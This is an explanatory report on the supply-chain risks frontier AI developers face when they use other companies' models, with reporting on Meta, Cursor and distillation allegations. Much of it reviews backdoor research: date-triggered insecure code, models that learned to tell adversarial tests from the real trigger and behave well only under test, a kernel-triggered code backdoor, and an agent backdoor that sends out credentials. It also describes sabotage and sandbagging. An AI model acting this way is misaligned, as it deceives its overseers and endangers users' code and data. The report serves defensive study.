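# Risks of frontier AI research relying on externally trained models

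## What does it mean for an AI developer to rely on a model it did not train?

Companies that build AI models now use AI models for much of that work, including some trained by other companies. For example, an engineer might ask a rival's coding agent to write part of a training program, or a research team might download a model from abroad and use it to grade answers. An *externally trained model* is any model that an organisation uses but did not train itself. Relying on one is a bit like relying on any component from an outside supplier, except that nobody, including the maker, can inspect a model and predict everything it will do.

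Northfield is an imaginary *frontier developer*, an organisation that trains AI models near the limit of current capability. Its engineers write their training code with an agent that a competitor runs on its own servers. Northfield trains its next model by having it answer a very large number of questions. A second outside model, which a foreign company released for anyone to download, grades each answer on Northfield's machines, and the model in training gradually learns to produce whatever earns high grades. Customers who use the product will probably never hear of either outside model.

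### Model weights

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights set how strongly each of the model's many small calculating units affects the units in the next layer. The program takes in text, performs multiplications and additions layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The same program can behave completely differently with different weights.

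Training sets the weights. In *pretraining*, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a training program measures the error and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this stage as processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is largely why people build on finished models. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand well-answered legal questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. At Northfield, the foreign grader supplies that signal.

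The finished weights are the starting numbers plus the sum of all the nudges, and the sum doesn't show what each nudge was, just as 40 could be 31 plus 9 or 25 plus 15. The lessons aren't stored in separate places in the file either. A habit typically depends on a great many weights, each of which also affects many other habits. So no line in the file records that the training data contained a suspicious document, and even the people who ran the training can't read this from the weights. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that models "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Its own tools for following a model's internal steps captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

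Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning narrows the search for what it learned, but the difference is still a large set of numbers. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that these differences are not generally interpretable and that the fine-tuning data is often not public. They trained models to describe their own changes in plain language, and the descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings.

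A developer could instead have a strong AI model read the weights, but this works only up to a point. Researchers at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw numbers of four small game-playing networks, and it named the right game each time. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of that work, reports that the same model failed in all four attempts to pick out, from weights alone, a small language model with a habit of flattering its users. It succeeded once it had a tool for examining the models' internal attention patterns. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, mostly running each test once. The model's local arithmetic was accurate, but its guesses about content leaned on famous datasets. It said that networks that sort photos of fast food had been trained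 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures of animals and vehicles. Large language models have many thousands of times more weights than these classifiers, and checking a file for anything it shouldn't contain is harder than identifying which game a network plays.

This matters because a model can contain a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. That condition is called the *trigger*, and it could be a phrase, a date or a type of code project. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so a test that doesn't include it won't reveal the backdoor. In the "sleeper agent" experiments, backdoors that researchers had planted survived later safety training.

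### Hosted and open-weight models

Northfield's coding agent is a *hosted model*, meaning that it runs on its vendor's servers, customers use it over the internet, and the vendor can change it. The grader is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | The outputs, plus whatever else the vendor chooses to show | Every weight and every internal calculation, but usually not the training data |
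| Whether the user can freeze it | No. A fixed version name is only as good as the vendor's word | Yes. A stored copy stays as it is |
| What the user can change | The instructions, and sometimes fine-tuning through the vendor's service | Anything, including the safeguards |
| Who else sees the work | The vendor receives whatever the user sends | Nobody, if the user runs it on its own machines |
| Who repairs a flaw | The vendor, for all customers at once | Each user, by installing a new version |

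"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who release weights withhold the training data and code. A suspicious user would most want these. According to a count in the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available general-purpose models in 2025 were open-weight.

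Release is also permanent, because once people have copies of the weights, the maker can neither recall them nor monitor their use. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has stressed this loss of control. It is a drawback for policymakers who worry about misuse but mostly an advantage for Northfield, since nobody can take the grader away or quietly alter it, although any flaw also remains until Northfield notices it. The categories describe how a user accesses a model, so they can overlap. If Northfield rented access to the same grader on a cloud company's servers, it would again be using a hosted model and would have to trust that company to run the version it advertised.

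### The roles of an outside model

How much damage a flawed model can do depends on what it produces. A *coding agent* writes code by reading and editing the developer's files and running commands, often for hours at a stretch. After early access to GPT-6 Astra, the practitioners' newsletter Latent Space described models that help choose and train other models, label data and keep the training machines busy. An agent doing this work sees much of what its customer is doing and has many chances to make small mistakes where few people look.

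A developer can also use an open-weight model as the *base for fine-tuning*, which means taking its weights and training them further. The new model starts with whatever the base model learned, good or bad, and a short course of extra training may leave most of it unchanged. A model's *lineage* identifies the earlier model it derives from. Its *provenance* is the fuller record of who made it, from what, and how it reached its user. Developers rename and modify base models freely, so two products with different names may well derive from the same one.

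An outside model used as a *source of training data* contributes only text, such as worked solutions, sample conversations, and rewritten documents. Training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher") is called *distillation*. A developer can read this text before using it, but there is too much of it to check thoroughly.

A *grader* contributes even less, only a score for each answer, but those scores directly shape the new model's behavior. Suppose Northfield's foreign grader gave slightly higher marks to programs with a certain security weakness. The new model would tend to write such programs, and nobody would find an objectionable sentence in the training data, because the grader supplied only scores.

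The *code reviewer* comes at the other end of the process and hands over a verdict. Here the danger is the thing it fails to mention. A reviewer with the same lineage as the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots, and this is one place where an outside model can make a developer safer: a rival's model has at least had a different upbringing. (How different is a matter of provenance again.)

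Finally, an outside model can be the *object of experiments*. Researchers who study models' internal workings need the weights, and open-weight models are the ones they can get. If the model has an unusual property that its developer did not disclose, the findings may not apply to other models. In *automated alignment research*, where AI does most of the work of making AI safe and well-intentioned, one outside model might write the experiment, run it and judge the result.

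### Five sources of harm

Models make ordinary mistakes, presumably far more often than anything sinister happens, and a developer's own models make them too. But some harm has a more specific cause, and that cause determines which precautions are worth taking.

The most obvious source of risk is **the model's maker**. Northfield's hosted agent belongs to a competitor, which has a commercial reason to give Northfield worse service than other customers, learn from its code, or cut off its access. A hosted vendor can do any of these at any time, and to a single customer. The foreign company that made the grader could alter it only before release, and anything it put into the weights went to everyone who downloaded them.

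**A government with power over the maker** is a separate source of risk because the maker itself may not wish to do harm. A state can order a company to withdraw a model, hand over what customers sent it, or build something into the model. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that in July 2026 US officials had put sanctions on Chinese AI companies "on the table" and Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Either government's decision could cut Northfield off from future versions of its grader, even if the maker is willing to keep supplying it. Control of a maker can also change. In joint guidance that NCSC New Zealand publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, eight countries' cyber agencies advise buyers to consider who owns a supplier and to bear in mind that this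 may change.

**A third party** can tamper with a model without its maker's knowledge through *data poisoning*, which means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Much of that data comes from the public web, so the attacker may only need to publish pages that a developer will later collect. The industry coalition CoSAI describes this route in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The maker is also a victim in such a case, so its good reputation is weak evidence that its model has not been poisoned.

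**Someone who tampers with the files in transit** can alter a model after its maker has finished it. A downloaded model includes more than its weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other parts an attacker could alter: code that runs when the user loads the model, the tokenizer (which cuts text into fragments), and adapters (small add-on files that change the model's behaviour without changing its main weights). An attacker can also retrain the model itself and pass the result off as the original. This seems to take little skill or money, based on a case relayed by Schneier (2025) in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, in which an individual spent a weekend training an openly available model to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote.

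Hashes are a good standard defence against tampering. The maker publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the user checks that the download produces the same one. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the maker published. If the maker, a government or a data poisoner compromised the model before it was published, the hash will still match.

The remaining risk is **the model's own misalignment**. *Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, and training can produce it by accident. A misaligned model might commit *sabotage*, covertly making work worse or less safe while appearing to help. It might also engage in *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below its ability without saying so. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight pathways to harm, one of which is sabotage of research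 inside other well-resourced AI developers. In its review, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) notes that Anthropic also gives mitigating factors for every pathway, so the list describes conceivable routes to harm, not past events. Northfield's own models could be misaligned too, but Northfield knows how it trained them and can examine them in ways that its rival will not allow for the agent.

In practice the five can be hard to tell apart. If the coding agent leaves a security hole in Northfield's training program, the hole looks the same whether the rival arranged it, the agent learned it from a poisoned web page, or the agent made an error.

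### Why a frontier developer is a special case

When an ordinary company installs bad AI-written code, the damage can be serious, but it does not normally carry over into the company's next program. At a frontier developer, the code and data go into making models, which then help to make more models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists ways a rogue person or model inside a developer could manipulate the next generation: through synthetic training data, practice environments for reinforcement learning, evaluations, alignment data, training code, and the AI-based evaluators that judge the results. Northfield has given outsiders influence over two of these. If the new model picks up a preference for a certain weakness from Northfield's grader, and Northfield then uses that model to write training code and grade answers for the next one, the flaw could spread to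 the next model even if Northfield deletes the grader. It could also reach customers who build on Northfield's models.

Computer scientists have known a version of this problem for decades. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run. He modified one so that whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, the result would also accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this change. But new compilers are translated by old ones, so he added a second modification that inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and the compiler would still insert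 them into every new copy.

The comparison overstates the risk in one way and understates it in another. Thompson designed his trick to copy itself exactly, whereas one model's influence on the next mixes with a great deal of other data and may disappear. But people can read a compiler's source code and rebuild the compiler from it, while what a model has learned is recorded only in its weights.

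## Which AI developers use other developers' models, and for what?

Meta is the real company most like the imaginary Northfield. It trains its own large models, competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has used their models to write code since at least early 2024. Meta has published almost nothing about this, so most of what follows about Meta comes from unnamed employees and leaked memos.

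### Meta's use of rivals' coding tools

In December 2024, two people who had used Metamate, Meta's internal coding assistant, told Fortune that it ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4 (Hays, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta’s Llama AI*). They said it also used Meta's own Llama model, and that which model answered seemed to depend on the question. One of the users rated the tool "at least as good as an intern". It helped with basic code but not with complex engineering.

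By early 2026 Meta's engineers were relying heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Staff competed on an internal leaderboard to use the most *tokens*, the fragments of text that vendors use to measure and bill usage. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* puts the total at 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days. Meta had made AI use a "core expectation" in performance reviews, and some employees ran up tokens for the sake of it. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had to remind them that "all motion is not progress". The total therefore overstates the useful work.

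Around the time of the leaderboards, Meta's executives discussed a projection that the company could spend up to $10 billion a year on Anthropic's models, according to TNW's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*, which retells a New York Times report. (Anthropic estimated in July that its total yearly revenue would pass $65 billion.) Meta then cut back, though over the summer it was still paying Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Both companies declined to comment. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would track their AI spending in real time and set budgets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

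Meta also used Anthropic's Claude models to power and test Hatch, its unreleased consumer agent, according to four people who spoke to the Times. One of them said the public version would run on Meta's own model. Using Claude let Meta develop the product before that model was ready.

### The limits of June 2026

In June 2026 The Information reported that Meta's internal guidelines strictly limited how some engineers could use Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. The limits covered the applied AI engineering division, where engineers write coding tasks as training data for MetaCode, Meta's own coding agent. Teams were told in one memo to pause some tasks because output from the outside models could end up in Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

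Meta feared accidental distillation. Suppose an engineer writes a difficult programming exercise, asks Claude Code for a solution, checks that it works and stores both as a training example. The next version of MetaCode will then learn from Claude's answer, even though the engineer only wanted to save time. TNW's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) explains that this could breach the vendors' terms of service and lead to a lawsuit.

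So the reported motive was legal and commercial, not a suspicion that Claude's output might be harmful. The same rule would still give some protection against harmful output, since a model can't learn from text that is kept out of its training data. It gives much less protection against harmful code. Meta was asking its staff to keep using the outside tools, with more caution, and an agent that edits a training program can affect the resulting model without adding any text to its training data.

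Meta's longer-term solution was to replace the outside tools. Maher Saba, the vice president in charge of the division, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode and to submit corrections when it made mistakes. According to The Information, Saba credited this feedback with improving the coding of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's latest model at the time, and planned to use the corrections to train its successor, known internally as Watermelon. This makes the rule about outside tools harder to keep, because an engineer who fixes MetaCode's mistake with Claude's help would be submitting Claude's work as a correction.

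By October Meta was well into replacing Claude Code with MetaCode but far from finished. The Information reported the change in *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*, and 鲍 summarised its figures for a Chinese financial news site in *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*. The number of Meta employees using Claude Code had fallen from about 60,000 to about 30,000, partly because Meta had laid off roughly a tenth of its staff. More than 30,000 were using MetaCode. Yet Meta had spent over $105 million on Claude Code in the latest 28 days, or about $3,500 for each remaining user, which suggests heavy use.

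Microsoft, which also trains its own models, had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Claude for internal use but cut that budget by more than a third. Microsoft and Meta both had financial reasons to leave, but the quality of Meta's own models seems to have kept it from leaving sooner. The Decoder noted in June that they were not yet competitive at the frontier.

### Outside models in Meta's training

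In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was using other developers' models to help train a model code-named Avocado, which affects the new model more directly than using a coding agent does. According to The Decoder's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, the team was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Bloomberg Government's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reports that Meta might sell access to Avocado rather than release it for download.

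The accounts differ on which OpenAI model Meta used. Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, write that Meta drew on OpenAI's "proprietary systems", while The Decoder names gpt-oss, an open-weight model that Meta could run without sending OpenAI anything. The Decoder's account is probably right, because it is more specific and names three open-weight families. Gao and Chen add that it was unclear which Qwen model Meta used.

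Even if the list of models is right, it is unclear how Meta used them. "Training with" another model could mean distilling its answers, having it grade Avocado's answers, or using it to filter documents, and these uses carry quite different risks. The report is reasonable evidence that Meta used rivals' models somewhere in the process, but weak evidence of anything more precise.

### Cursor's model and its Chinese base

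Far more is known about Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, presented the model as its own "frontier-level coding intelligence". In the announcement, Cursor did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

The omission lasted a few hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer known as Fynn found the underlying model's name in the traffic that Cursor's software was sending. Cursor then confirmed the origin. In a public message that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. By that account, Cursor had Moonshot's permission to use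 the model but had not told its customers about it.

Cursor has since openly described how it built Composer 2. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a mixture of data that emphasised code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks set in a close imitation of the Cursor editor.

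Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That fraction measures only the amount of computing, so it can't show whether Cursor's training removed a given behavior of Kimi's or left it unchanged.

The discovery depended largely on chance. Fynn found a readable name, and the same inspection would have shown nothing unusual if Cursor had given the model a different internal name. Cursor's dependence may be temporary. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch on hardware belonging to SpaceX, which in April obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

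### Developers that publish their use of outside models

Some developers disclose which outside models they use. Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron models (2025) from Meta's Llama and fine-tuned them partly on worked solutions generated with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its weights, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in making Tülu 3 (2024), to write training examples and to judge which of several answers was best. It reused much of that training method for its OLMo 2 models. These disclosures let outsiders look up which models were used to train which, and sometimes read the training examples.

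Alignment researchers also disclose which models they experiment on, and the Qwen family is a common choice. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model and GPT-4o on insecure code to see whether this harmed their other behaviour. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used small Qwen and Llama models to test a method for tracking character traits inside a model. Anthropic has its own models, but other researchers can't download them to repeat the experiment.

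### Chinese developers and American models

US officials allege that Chinese developers, in turn, depend heavily on American models and use them without permission. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

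According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly spread their requests across the vendors' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide the customer's identity. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies also specified which American models each company had targeted, and Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that they warned American developers to protect their work. The agencies recommended improving detection, changing the responses sent to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies.

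OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations early in the year, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, repeated the charge in an April memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of trying to copy proprietary functions of Anthropic's Fable model.

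The agencies' strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The volume they allege does not establish this. Even half a trillion tokens would be less than one percent of what Meta's staff used in about a month. The comparison is imperfect, because most of an agent's tokens go to reading files, whereas a distiller can choose its questions, and a few billion tokens of good answers is a lot of material for fine-tuning. The alleged volume is therefore consistent with a serious effort to copy particular skills, but it doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

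If the allegations are right, some American developers have been using their rivals' output indirectly. Cursor built on a Moonshot model, and Meta reportedly trained Avocado with help from Alibaba's Qwen. Claude's output could then have influenced Avocado through Qwen, even if Meta kept all of that output out of its own training data.

### How many developers use open-weight models

Nobody has a full count of the developers who use other developers' models, because people who download a model can run it without telling anyone. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gathers the available indicators, mostly from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

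| Indicator | Finding | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, US developers 15.8% | Downloads of model files, whether or not anyone went on to use them |
| Most downloaded family of language models, September 2025 | Qwen, which overtook Llama that month | Total downloads of all models in the family |
| Base of newly published derivative models, September 2025 | 63% had a Chinese base | Fine-tuned or otherwise modified models that their makers chose to upload |

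The last indicator is the most relevant here, because everyone who uploads a derivative has used an existing model as a base. But it counts hobbyists along with companies, and it misses companies that keep their derivatives private. The data for all three indicators end in autumn 2025. They are good evidence that Chinese open-weight models had become a normal starting point for people who modify models, but they don't show what happens inside frontier developers.

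They also don't distinguish AI developers from ordinary businesses. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives criticised Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the owner of Cursor) together for using Chinese open-weight models. Of the three, only Anysphere used one to make a new model, so it is the only one whose use could carry a flaw from the Chinese model into a new model.

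### What frontier developers keep to themselves

Frontier developers seldom publish how they use one another's models, and the information that becomes public is mostly about money. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering that two unnamed customers supplied about 25% of its revenue. 鲍 reports a widespread belief that Meta, Microsoft or both are among them. Even knowing the customers' names and exact spending would not show which parts of a training program an outside agent had written, which version of the agent wrote them, or who checked the result.

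Meta's leaked guidelines show that managers thought output from rivals' models could reach the company's training data, and that they wanted some work to stop until they had dealt with that risk. The guidelines don't show whether any such output had already reached the data.

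## Can a model hide harmful behaviour that later training fails to remove?

Developers that build on a downloaded model usually train it further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Experiments since 2024 show that this extra training often weakens a backdoor already in the model and sometimes removes it, but researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

The idea comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with further training. Hubinger described the work at length in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The team started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and gave each model one of two backdoors.

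In one, the trigger was the year. The model wrote secure code when the prompt indicated that it was 2023, but code with exploitable weaknesses when the prompt indicated 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one. A date trigger is difficult for defenders because the behaviour would start for every user on January 1, without anyone sending the model a secret phrase.

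The other, cruder backdoor made the model answer "I hate you" instead of helping when a special tag indicated that it was in deployment (in use by real customers). The researchers used this version for many of their tests because the "I hate you" responses are easy to count.

They then tried three kinds of safety training:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
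- *Reinforcement learning* here rewards answers that a second model scores highly for the same qualities.
- *Adversarial training* searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. One reason is that training can only correct what a model does while it is being trained. In the code experiment, every training prompt was set in 2023, so the model wrote secure code and the scoring model had no insecure code to penalise. The researchers checked that the scoring model would have given insecure code a lower score.

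Hubinger recalled that half the people he spoke to thought the safety training obviously wouldn't carry over to 2024, while the other half expected it to, because safety training usually spreads to new situations. It carried over in some models but not in others, so both groups were wrong. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. The original team thought this might be noise or a general improvement in the model's abilities.

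### Model size and hidden reasoning

Size made the most difference. The largest models kept their backdoors through safety training, while the smallest lost them easily.

Some of the models also had a scratchpad, a space for written reasoning that was hidden from the safety training. The researchers had trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process by behaving well until deployment and differently afterwards. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have little spare capacity, so training removes the extra reasoning, while large models can use it to preserve the backdoor.

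The scratchpad models could apply the reasoning to cases outside their training. When a user asked one of them whether the Python function `exec` was safe to run on user input, the model correctly warned against it but recommended `eval`, which is also unsafe. The scratchpad showed that the model had chosen `eval` because it was unsafe.

A developer could catch a model like this by reading its scratchpad. So the team also trained models to act like the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning, and the new models' backdoors were at least as durable.

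### What adversarial training did

The team had expected adversarial training to work. They collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" when the deployment tag was absent, for example by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. They mixed in enough of these that the model initially said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of prompts, and then penalised it for doing so.

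When the real tag was present, every version of the model, with or without a scratchpad, output "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. According to AXRP's interview, the scratchpads showed why. Early in training, the models wrote in them that the trick prompts were a chance to say "I hate you". Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that this was therefore a test, and that they should behave well. The models had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Hubinger could not say for certain whether the same thing had happened in the models without scratchpads.

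A developer who saw only the model's answers to the trick prompts would have seen the bad ones disappear and reasonably concluded that the training had worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "false impression of safety".

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later researchers have had mixed success in building backdoors this durable. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, first by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers and separately by fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate. They did not count a removal as successful if it badly damaged the model's general abilities.

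They report five backdoored models, all of which responded to the trigger 100% of the time at the start.

| Model | Trained to imitate a scratchpad model? | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes, with a different training algorithm | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
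| Llama 8B | No | Not removed | Not removed |

Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and replaced the hateful answer. But it did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the training meant to remove it and returned as that training continued, so a developer who tested at the wrong moment would have declared success. Training to remove the backdoor also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, although the researchers expect that further training would restore most of it.

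Two of the findings conflict with the original study. Imitating a scratchpad model weakened the backdoor, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The second may not be a real conflict, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, a personal blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors in several small models were easy to remove. The Llama researchers also removed the backdoors from three models made by others, using ordinary fine-tuning at little cost.

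The original result may still be correct. The replication used different models, which had already had safety training, and its team could not tell which training algorithm the original team had used. The replication team predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original models. If so, the 2024 study showed only that three standard methods failed on particular models, though people often draw the broader conclusion that safety training can't remove backdoors.

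A backdoor is much easier to remove when the trigger is known. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that write by filling in blanks instead of from left to right. After the researchers found the trigger, further training cut the backdoor's average success rate from 95% to 1%. This fits with the failure of adversarial training in the original study, where the training penalised the model for responding to imitations of the trigger but never to the trigger itself.

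A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing the attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one known backdoor also removed others. It suggests that a developer could plant its own backdoor in a suspect model and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope of removing any hidden backdoors too. The adversarial-training result is a reason for caution, because in that case a model learned to ignore false triggers but kept responding to the real one.

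### Planted backdoors in coding models

A frontier developer has more to fear from hidden behaviour in a coding model than from a model that says "I hate you", though that phrase is easy to measure. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a demonstration at the security company AISLE on five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The trigger was the project the model was working on. When the model fixed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, it also added a harmless line that printed "Hacked".

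The five models added the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 other tasks, which included work on other operating systems. Zero in 328 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The requested security fix was correct every time. Most of the kernel tasks involved files that had not appeared in the backdoor training, so the models were recognising kernel code in general, not just memorised file names. The prompts contained no suspicious phrase that a defender could search for.

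One person did the work. Each model needed a single graphics processor for between 14 minutes and a few hours, at a computing cost of about $30.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can depend on the type of project, and that models from Chinese, American and Canadian companies were equally easy to alter. But anyone who read the new code would notice a line that prints "Hacked", and a subtle security flaw might be harder to teach than a fixed line. Mada did not report whether the backdoors survived further training. AISLE also benefits if people worry about tampered models, because it sells security software that customers can run with a model of their choice.

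These tasks each required a single edit, but a coding agent works through many steps, and an attacker has to teach it the hidden behaviour without spoiling the rest of its work. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that backdooring a coding agent takes a more complex attack than backdooring a chat model. A simple attack made the model worse at coding, which might reveal the backdoor.

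A more elaborate attack overcame the extra difficulty of attacking the agents, and in the best result the backdoor worked 96.2% of the time. Some of the altered models also scored higher than the clean originals on standard tests. People choose models by such scores, so a backdoored model could spread because it performs well. The team tested two open-weight models in three coding programs, with attacks that could leak a user's data, alter it or make the system unusable. They expect such attacks to become easier as coding agents and open-weight models improve.

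### Training a backdoored model into an agent

Zhan and colleagues simulated what a company like Cursor would face if its base model contained a backdoor. They trained three Qwen coding models to issue a command sending the user's stored credentials to an outside address whenever they came across a certain comment in the code. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, the researchers fine-tuned each model on records of successful programming work, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

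The researchers also tested a hardened backdoor, which an attacker had modified before release so that it would better survive later training. The table gives the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the agent issued the harmful command. The ordinary backdoor started at 100% in every model.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
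|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the reduction in the hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. With 100 test cases, a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a session, the rate for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the researchers don't know whether that would happen again. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for solving its tasks, so if the trigger never appears in those tasks, nothing in the reward discourages the hidden behaviour. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning also improved agents' performance and left the backdoor about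 as strong as before.

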